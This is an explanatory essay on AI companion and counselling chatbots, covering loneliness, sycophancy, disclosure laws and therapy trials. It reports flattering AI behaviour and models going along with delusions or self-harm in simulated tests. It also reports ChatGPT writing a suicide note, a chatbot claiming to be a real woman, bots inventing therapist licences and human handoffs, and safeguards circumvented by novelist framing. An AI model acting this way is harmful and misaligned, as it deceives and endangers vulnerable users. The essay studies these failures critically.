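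The researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. They asked about loneliness and AI use at one point in time, so they don't know which came first. Even if they did, something else could still explain the link.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 teenagers have just moved to a new town. Of these, 60% are lonely and 60% use an AI companion. Among the rest, 20% are lonely and 25% use one. Suppose too that using the companion makes no difference to loneliness in either group. Then 112 of the 320 companion users (35%) are lonely, compared with 168 of the 680 non-users (25%). The users are lonelier as a group only because a larger share of them have just moved.

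### Users with nobody to displace

Defenders of AI companions object that displacement is a problem only for people who have company to lose. A housebound widower whose friends have died has little company for Replika to displace, and if he would otherwise be watching television, talking to the chatbot may well be better for him.

 

The objection is valid for some people, but for fewer than it seems. A chatbot can relieve a friendless person's loneliness just enough that they stop looking for friends. Some people also feel that they have nobody when they do have someone. One user of an AI companion in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", which may or may not have been true.

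There is also no good evidence that isolated people do well with these apps. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. This could be because the unhappiest isolated people are the most likely to seek support. Dunn says that whether chatbots help severely lonely people is an urgent and unanswered question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she compares chatbots to a snack that is worth eating if you are starving and nothing else is available.

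Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In another of Dunn's experiments, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. For an isolated user, a chatbot that helps them write to an estranged sister is probably a better confidant than one that only listens.

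### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly with the reward model.

This process can produce flattery even if nobody involved wants it. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal replies, people choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the agreeing reply scores higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. That small advantage applies every time, and training pushes the chatbot towards higher scores, so it can end up agreeing with users far more than 55% of the time.

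Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest a related problem, since people's first impressions of a relationship-seeking chatbot overstated how much they would like it after a month.

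Sycophancy matters especially in a confidant, who usually hears only one side of a quarrel. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Participants who got a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

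The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised, but they show how a chatbot's excessive agreement might add to isolation and dependence. A man who feels vindicated after every row with his wife has less reason to talk to her and more reason to return to the chatbot. Because users like sycophantic replies, a company can't rely on their ratings to detect the problem.

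### Recognising distress and going along with it

Agreement is most dangerous when the user has lost touch with reality. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations. A separate AI model played 30 invented users based on features of 40 real cases. The users' distress grew until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Each user had two versions with the same distress, but only one had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was godlike or that they had a spiritual mission.

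When told to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate nearly as often in the delusional conversations as in the others, but several still failed to act on it. In the most dangerous phase, the small open model OLMo-3-7B pointed users towards help in 8.3% of its replies in delusional conversations, compared with 37.2% in the others. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B responded properly to a user's self-harm in the ordinary conversation, but treated the self-harm as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

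The longer a model had gone along with a delusion, the less likely it was to intervene. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that its earlier agreement made it less able to disagree later. Comforting the user did not explain the difference between the two kinds of conversation, so a chatbot can apparently comfort someone who is afraid without agreeing with the belief behind the fear.

Telling the weaker models to assess distress first made them less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but not in delusional ones. They endorsed delusions less when they assessed whether the user was delusional and then got explicit guidance on how to reply. This depended on the model recognising the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages.

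GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, against 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller models. Developers can therefore largely avoid the problem, at least in conversations of 16 turns with simulated users. The results are more worrying for apps built on small open models, and they don't show what happens over months of conversation with a real person.

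### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Before her suicide, Sophie Rottenberg told a ChatGPT therapist called Harry what she hid from her own therapist, her parents and her best friend. She was not isolated. NPR reports that she had moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist and doctors, and that her father is a psychologist who studies depression.

She had mostly used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She turned it into Harry with a popular prompt from Reddit. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a long list of steps, including professional help and a crisis line. It did not assess how much danger she was in. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said it also never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the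 third time she asked.

Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that her daughter might still be alive. She may be right that the chatbot took the place of talking to people, but the log can't show what her daughter would have done without it. Reiley also says her daughter was deeply ashamed of her condition, and people hid suicidal thoughts from therapists and families long before chatbots existed.

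The case shows that someone with attentive parents and a therapist can confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot for months without any of them knowing, and that the version of ChatGPT at the time failed to involve them. It doesn't show how often this happens. Families and journalists read the logs of people who died, but rarely those of people who felt better and called their therapist. To find out whether chatbots make people more secretive, researchers would need to compare how often suicidal people who do and don't use chatbots tell another person.

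### Limits that companies have tried

The mildest limit is a break reminder, which ChatGPT began showing during long sessions in August 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion apps to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. OpenAI's announcement of its reminders included no figures on whether they worked. The closest evidence comes from gambling, where a meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) found that pop-up messages had moderate effects on behaviour, though many of the experiments took place in laboratories. Reminders do little harm if users can dismiss them, but one that interrupts a painful disclosure could feel like a brush-off.

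Companies can also train models to discourage emotional reliance. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards on this after an update. That figure measures the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't show that users became less dependent. Kirk and colleagues' trial is more encouraging, because people became less attached to the more reserved versions and found them just as helpful. But its participants started with a reserved chatbot, whereas an existing user would see a familiar one become more distant. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told her companion, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship."

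Age limits go further. In October 2025, facing lawsuits over harm to young users, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. A ban can protect teenagers from one app's tactics, but they may lie about their age or move to a less careful app, and Character.AI can't easily measure what they do elsewhere. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing the company, complained that it had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become dependent.

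Withdrawing or changing a model affects everyone attached to it, and the evidence of distress is clearer here. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users felt that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt the companion's identity was lost tended to mourn it. Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention resources. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes similar feelings of loss among Replika users after the company made abrupt changes.

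OpenAI faced the same reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

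There is a case for withdrawing a model that flatters people or keeps them from sleeping, but nobody has shown that its users then turn to friends rather than another chatbot. Advance notice gives users time to save their conversations and tell someone what they are losing, but it doesn't remove the distress. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose in the final week even though they had signed up for four weeks.

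## Honesty about being a machine

Almost everyone who opens ChatGPT or Replika knows that it is software, but the chatbot can still mislead them about itself. It might claim to be human, to have credentials such as a therapist's licence, or to have feelings or a life history that it lacks. It might also promise something the product can't do. Each of these breaks a separate duty, so a chatbot can keep one while breaking another. For example, a bot that opens every chat by saying it is an AI can still claim to have treated hundreds of patients.

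### Claiming to be human

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mental faculties had declined after a stroke. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York City. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but he apparently believed the chatbot. He fell on his way to the address and died of his injuries.

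In its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, Anthropic tells Claude to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave in its own products and in those other developers build through its API. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Such commitments are hardest to apply in role-play, because the user has asked for something untrue.

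Suppose a chatbot has been playing a ship's captain called Mara for an hour when the user writes, "I can't stop crying. Are you real?" Mara would say yes. The question could be part of the story, or the user may badly want to know whether a person is there. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the user is asking "sincerely", which Claude has to judge from text alone.

A chatbot doesn't need to be certain that a user is sincerely asking whether it is a machine before it breaks character. Suppose deceiving someone in distress is 20 times as bad as needlessly interrupting a story. The chatbot should then break character whenever the chance that the question is sincere exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The 20 is invented, but if a user says they are crying, the chance is probably above any reasonable threshold.

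When a crying user asks "Are you real?", the question can also mean "does anyone care?" or "will somebody come?" A good reply states plainly that the user is talking to an AI, not a person, and then asks about the crying. Stopping after the disclosure would be honest but would leave the user alone with the problem.

### Claiming credentials

A licence means that someone has checked a therapist's training and that a board can discipline them. A user who believes a chatbot's claim to be licensed will think that somebody is accountable for its advice. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that user-made therapist bots on Instagram claimed to be licensed and invented licence numbers when asked for proof. That August, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over a similar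 complaint.

California has also passed a law, AB 489, which extends existing rules on unlicensed health professionals to companies that develop or deploy AI, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It forbids them to state or imply that a licensed professional provides the AI's output. The word "imply" matters because a profile that calls a bot "Dr" and shows a white coat can mislead people without mentioning a licence. Some states go further and ban AI therapy.

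It is less clear what a chatbot should do when the user asks it to play a therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did with Harry. She had created Harry herself, so she presumably knew he had no licence. A chatbot can adopt a therapist's manner, such as asking open questions, without making up a professional history. If the user asks whether it is qualified, it should drop the persona and say no.

Even users who know a chatbot is a machine may expect too much of it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a "therapeutic misconception", in which simulated empathy and validation lead users to overestimate a chatbot's ability to provide therapy. This can happen without the chatbot saying anything false. A chatbot playing a therapist should therefore also mention what a real therapist would do that it can't, such as noticing a missed appointment.

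### Claiming feelings or a past

Nobody has settled whether AI systems can have feelings, but no chatbot has cared for a mother with dementia. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when told to reply like a peer. They had three small models reply to posts from two online communities for people affected by Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, then compared the results with replies from community members.

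The human carers drew heavily on their own lives. First-person singular pronouns made up 4.2% of the words in their replies, against 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote "you" about twice as often as the humans did. The researchers read 637 of the AI replies closely and found that some, mostly from Llama, claimed outright to have had similar experiences, such as "I've been there too". Others used the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests that the model has listened to carers and learned from them. GPT-4o-mini usually kept to the more honest "many caregivers share these feelings".

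Goel and colleagues don't report how often the false claims occurred or how carers would react to them, and larger models may behave better. But the study shows that a harmless-sounding instruction can lead a model to invent a past.

An invented past could help in some cases. A daughter who feels guilty about moving her mother into a care home may find "I felt guilty too" more comforting than "many people feel guilty about this", and people already find replies less comforting when they know an AI wrote them. But if the chatbot writes that its own father settled in within a month, she may treat the story as evidence about care homes and base a decision on it, even though it never happened. Goel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should instead help carers find real people's stories, shared with consent, or direct them to human peers when they need shared experience.

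Statements about a chatbot's feelings need more care because it is uncertain whether it has any. When a companion app writes "I love you", it goes beyond what anyone can support, and a flat statement that no AI could ever feel anything may do so too. A chatbot can usually avoid both by writing about the user's situation instead of its own feelings, as in "that sounds exhausting". Restraint also has a practical justification, because chatbots that simulated emotion in Kirk and colleagues' trial made people more attached.

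### Promising what the product can't do

False promises can be the most dangerous of the four, because people may stop looking for help they think is already coming. The parents of a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide sued OpenAI in November 2025. According to their lawsuit, ChatGPT told him it was letting a human take over the conversation, then said it couldn't do that when he asked whether it really could. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns of such illusions of human help, and notes that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot can't provide care in a crisis.

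Smaller promises are harder to judge. If a frightened user asks, "Will you stay with me tonight?", a typical assistant should say that it can answer for as long as they keep writing, but won't call or come to check on them if they stop, even though a simple yes seems kindest. It should also ask who could be with them. Promising "I'll always be here" is unsafe too, since the company may retire the model. Assistants also can't safely promise secrecy.

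### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all require some chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but the requirements differ. The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243), AGORA's copy of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

| | California SB 243 | New York companion law | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
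| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who gets a notice | All users, if the bot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human; also every user the company knows is a minor | Every user of an AI companion | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious |
| When | No set interval for adults; at least every three hours for known minors, with a reminder to take a break | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if it continues | By the first interaction, with no set repeat |
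| Penalties | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The two state laws also define companions differently. California covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT could well fall under that definition. New York covers only systems that simulate a relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a personal dialogue. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so general-purpose assistants have a better case for exemption there.

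California and New York law might not require a general-purpose assistant to remind an adult who confides in it that it is a machine. The assistant probably wouldn't mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, which is California's test, and it may not count as a companion under New York's law.

Both laws also require a crisis protocol. New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm, including self-injury without intent to die, and refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. California requires a similar referral and a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. It also requires companies to publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection or specifies what the chatbot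 should write besides the referral, so a company could comply with a fairly poor reply.

California added to its rules on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Like most California statutes, it should take effect the following 1 January, in 2027.

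SB 243's extra protections apply only to users a company knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors.

### The argument for repeated reminders

One notice would be enough if the only problem were that people mistook the chatbot for a human. The case for repeated reminders depends on people losing sight of the fact that they are talking to a machine during a long, warm conversation, and on this helping attachment to grow. It also depends on reminders bringing that fact back to mind, on this awareness weakening the attachment, and on the reminders doing less harm than they prevent.

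An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, both that the user is talking to an AI and that the AI has clear limits. The reminder about limits seems more useful, because many users already know they are talking to an AI but may not know that nobody will come to help.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the sociologist Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute most of this argument in a commentary published in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached despite knowing their companions weren't human. They add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them. A reminder could therefore encourage people to confide more,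 though experiments on this have had conflicting results, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry more about isolated users. Someone whose only support is a chatbot may feel even more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. They warn that in extreme cases a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user may want to join the companion in its own reality. They cite such a wish in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. The message shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder prompted it.

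The two objections to reminding users that a chatbot is a machine, that they already know and that the reminder may upset them, seem to conflict. But people can probably know something without having it in mind, much as a widower knows his wife is dead but feels it afresh when a letter arrives in her name. If so, supporters of reminders are right that a notice can bring the fact back to mind, and the remaining dispute is whether this weakens the user's attachment or only makes it sadder.

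### Knowing and responding socially

Knowing that a system is a machine probably doesn't, by itself, stop people from treating it like a person. In a 1990s experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when they answered on that computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. They also denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Weizenbaum's secretary likewise knew that ELIZA was a program but still wanted privacy with it.

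Social responses like these are largely automatic and don't depend on believing that the machine is a person. A notice that the system is a machine does little for someone who already knows that. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute similarly suggests that even better-designed on-screen warnings may fail to override deep tendencies of the human mind.

Lack of company may matter more. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) applies power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of companionship when they have fewer alternatives. Reminding lonely users that a chatbot is a machine doesn't give them another friend. The reminder might do more good if it came with an easy way to reach a friend.

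The three-hour interval also looks arbitrary. A New Yorker who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours gets at most the opening notice, however distressing the conversation. One who talks for three hours could get the next notice while telling the chatbot about a death. Undark's proposal would tie reminders to emotional conversations instead, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt in those conversations.

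Rubin and colleagues' work on AI labels suggests that a notice can change how people feel, while participants in Kirk and colleagues' study grew attached to something they knew was an AI. But neither study tested the effect of reminders on people who already relied on an AI companion.

The two researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. A useful trial would randomly assign existing users to a single opening notice, a notice every three hours, or notices that pause when the user is in distress. It would measure loneliness and suicidal thoughts as well as time spent in the app, because someone might close the app after a reminder and feel worse.

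## The chatbot as counsellor

A man who has panic attacks before meetings needs more from a counsellor than patient listening. A competent counsellor would start by assessing him, asking how often the attacks come, whether he drinks to get through them and whether a doctor has checked his heart. She would choose a method, such as having him face small meetings before large ones, and explain how it works. Over time she would build what therapists call a working alliance, the mix of trust and shared goals that keeps a client turning up and trying things. She would challenge him when he insisted that everyone at work thinks he is a fraud, and ask the next week how his meeting went. If she harmed him through incompetence, he could complain to a licensing board or sue her.

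*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of 17 features of good care, drawn from ten American and British guidelines and manuals. Some of them, such as managing medication, helping with housing and work, and getting a client into hospital when necessary, require someone who can act outside the conversation.

### What a chatbot can supply

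Chatbots are probably best at following a therapy's method. Manuals set out cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) step by step, and a model can follow the steps. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) compared licensed CBT therapists with a language model combined with software that steers its replies. In a double-blind evaluation, the AI scored higher on a standard scale of CBT skill. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for clinicians, reports that the study had 227 participants and that the lead researchers are affiliated with Limbic, the company that built the system.

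Fitting a technique to a particular client seems to be harder. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which a chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to individual users. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that in several sessions a chatbot kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a textbook term for seeing everything as either perfect or hopeless.

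A chatbot can also go through an assessment questionnaire, but it has only the user's words to go on, whereas a counsellor may notice that a client has lost weight or smells of alcohol in the morning. A general-purpose assistant may not attempt an assessment at all, as in Sophie Rottenberg's case. Chatbots also have difficulty challenging users, because training on human approval tends to make models sycophantic.

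Kai, an Israeli therapy chatbot that works inside ordinary messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations and can check in during difficult periods, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. General-purpose assistants mostly wait for the user to come back.

Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot can form a working alliance with a client. Users of Kai rated it about as warm and competent as human group therapists, and those who felt a stronger alliance improved more. Moore and colleagues argue that a real alliance requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. The disagreement is partly about whether an alliance is a feeling in the client or a relationship between two parties. If the feeling is enough to keep an anxious client practising their exercises, a chatbot may not need those human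 characteristics. But the link between alliance and improvement could also run the other way, because people who are getting better may think more kindly of whatever they are using.

No chatbot can provide accountability by itself. As Iftikhar pointed out in IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards*, no established regulatory framework covers violations by AI counsellors. A company could accept responsibility for them, or a clinician could do so by supervising the chatbot.

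### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence for AI counselling comes from a Dartmouth College study, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could then keep using it without prompts for another four.

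Therabot users improved by an average of 6.1 points in four weeks on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, while people on a waiting list improved by 2.6, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After eight weeks, the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2 points. An improvement of five points or more counts as clinically meaningful, and the average user exceeded that, but roughly two-fifths of the four-week improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

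For the other conditions, the researchers reported effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. The effect for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight weeks, while the effect for worries about weight fell from 0.82 to 0.63 over the same period.

The improvement in the waiting-list group shows why a comparison group matters. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many recover somewhat regardless of what they do. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who used another mental health chatbot, but without a comparison group it could not separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, Ryan McBain described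 a product marketed to schools on even weaker evidence. Its makers had data from 40 or 50 of 3,000 students and no control group, and the data showed no improvement in distress after three months.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. The 106 participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected only about one reply in 2,000. But at the same rate per person, a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections, and a product without reviewers would leave those replies uncorrected.

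The trial also excluded people with active suicidal ideation, mania or psychosis, as Moore and colleagues note. About 27% of participants were receiving other treatment. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapist probably like the idea. The results are good evidence that a supervised, purpose-built chatbot can help fairly willing adults over two months, but they are little evidence of whether an unsupervised one can.

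### Trials with a tougher comparison

People on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing out, so almost any daily activity might outperform a waiting list in a trial. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared Limbic Care, an app that delivers CBT through conversation, with a standard PDF workbook, in adults who were neither in therapy nor waiting for it. The app increased engagement, but over six weeks it was only "as safe and effective as digital workbooks", according to Limbic's *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*. Limbic employs the researchers, so any bias in their presentation would probably favour the app.

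A much larger trial, reported in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to the chatbot Kai, weekly face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that Kai's software flagged as suggesting acute risk. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.1 points more than either alternative on a 21-point scale, and also raised well-being more. It reduced depression more than the waiting list did, but not clearly more than group therapy. It made no difference to post-traumatic stress.

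The changes within each group make the anxiety result less impressive. Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai users and rose by about 1.2 in both the group therapy and waiting list groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Group therapy that reduces anxiety no better than a waiting list is also a poor measure of human care in general. Shoshani, who is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, told HCPLive that she would not frame the result as AI being "better than therapy". She suggested a weekly group may not have been enough during a long period of stress in Israel.

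*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by the same team, appears to report the same trial, with 995 students and nearly identical results, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

In a Swedish trial, AI took over only one part of the therapist's job, giving written feedback. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, enrolled 263 adults in an online CBT course with feedback from either a human or an AI. They told some participants the true source and misled others. Participants expected more from a human, but their anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026). Human experts had designed the course, and a psychologist reviewed the AI's feedback. If the finding holds up, one therapist could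 help more people this way while remaining responsible for them.

Fewer trials have tested general-purpose assistants. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind (a therapy app), ChatGPT or no intervention. ChatMind guided users through structured sessions, while the ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. Compared with no intervention, ChatMind and ChatGPT reduced depression by similar amounts on one measure (effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

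Kuta and colleagues' trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two, and only 39% of the ChatMind group finished their sessions, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. Participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. By contrast, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* that their counselling chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days. I expect specialised design to help at least a little, but these two trials don't settle whether it does.

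*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. Offering access is a different test from Therabot's daily prompts, but it is closer to what a health service would do.

Average effects across trials are smaller than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies of depression, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, and eight of anxiety, with an effect of almost zero. The depression effect is about two points on the 27-point depression questionnaire if the standard deviation is five points. A review of 18 trials from 2016 to 2024, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found average effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.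 Newer chatbots that use generative AI also reduced depression only modestly in a review described in Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), and the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible.

### Where chatbots fail

A chatbot can help users on average and still reply dangerously to a few of them. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2 for such replies, after instructing each model to follow good clinical practice. They wrote ten messages that signalled suicidal ideation, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Each model replied appropriately no more than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The better models replied appropriately to suicidal ideation about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama replied appropriately to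 delusions only about 45% of the time. No model told a user who claimed to be dead that the user was alive.

Five commercial therapy bots did worse. About half their replies were appropriate, though each bot answered only ten messages. Noni, from the support platform 7 Cups, sympathised with the user about their difficult feelings "after passing away".

In a separate test, the researchers described invented people with various conditions and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Most models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. This is weaker evidence about counselling, because a model that picks a harsh answer in a questionnaire may still respond kindly to a user with schizophrenia.

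Iftikhar and colleagues studied longer conversations. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors played the client in 110 sessions with models they had prompted to use CBT. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real transcripts. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, including reinforcing a user's negative beliefs, cultural insensitivity, poor handling of crises, and phrases such as "I understand" that create a false sense of connection. The study shows what can go wrong but not how often, and it did not apply the same review to human counsellors, some of whom also say "I understand" too readily.

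That study tested models that are now old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3. Newer models have improved in some respects. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely endorsed delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations.

The improvement is uneven. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes 2026 tests of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, on 16 conditions. Most of the chatbots now resisted repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found serious gaps. Safeguards on eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression were much easier to get around. Claude's Sonnet model and Grok did best, while recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed most of the time.

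In some of the researchers' prompts, the user hid their purpose, for instance by posing as a novelist. The failure rates therefore measure how easily someone can extract harmful advice, not how well a chatbot treats a person who openly asks for help. Even so, someone with an eating disorder may want help maintaining it, and a counsellor has to recognise that. Cansu Canca, one of the researchers, noted that some models were more guarded about insomnia or gambling than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which are far more dangerous. Companies seem to have started by fixing the problem that brought them lawsuits and bad publicity.

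Nobody knows how common harm is among ordinary users. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of harm but found their frequency unclear.

### The argument from scarcity

Many people with mental health problems get no care. Some people argue for offering them a chatbot because it is better than nothing.

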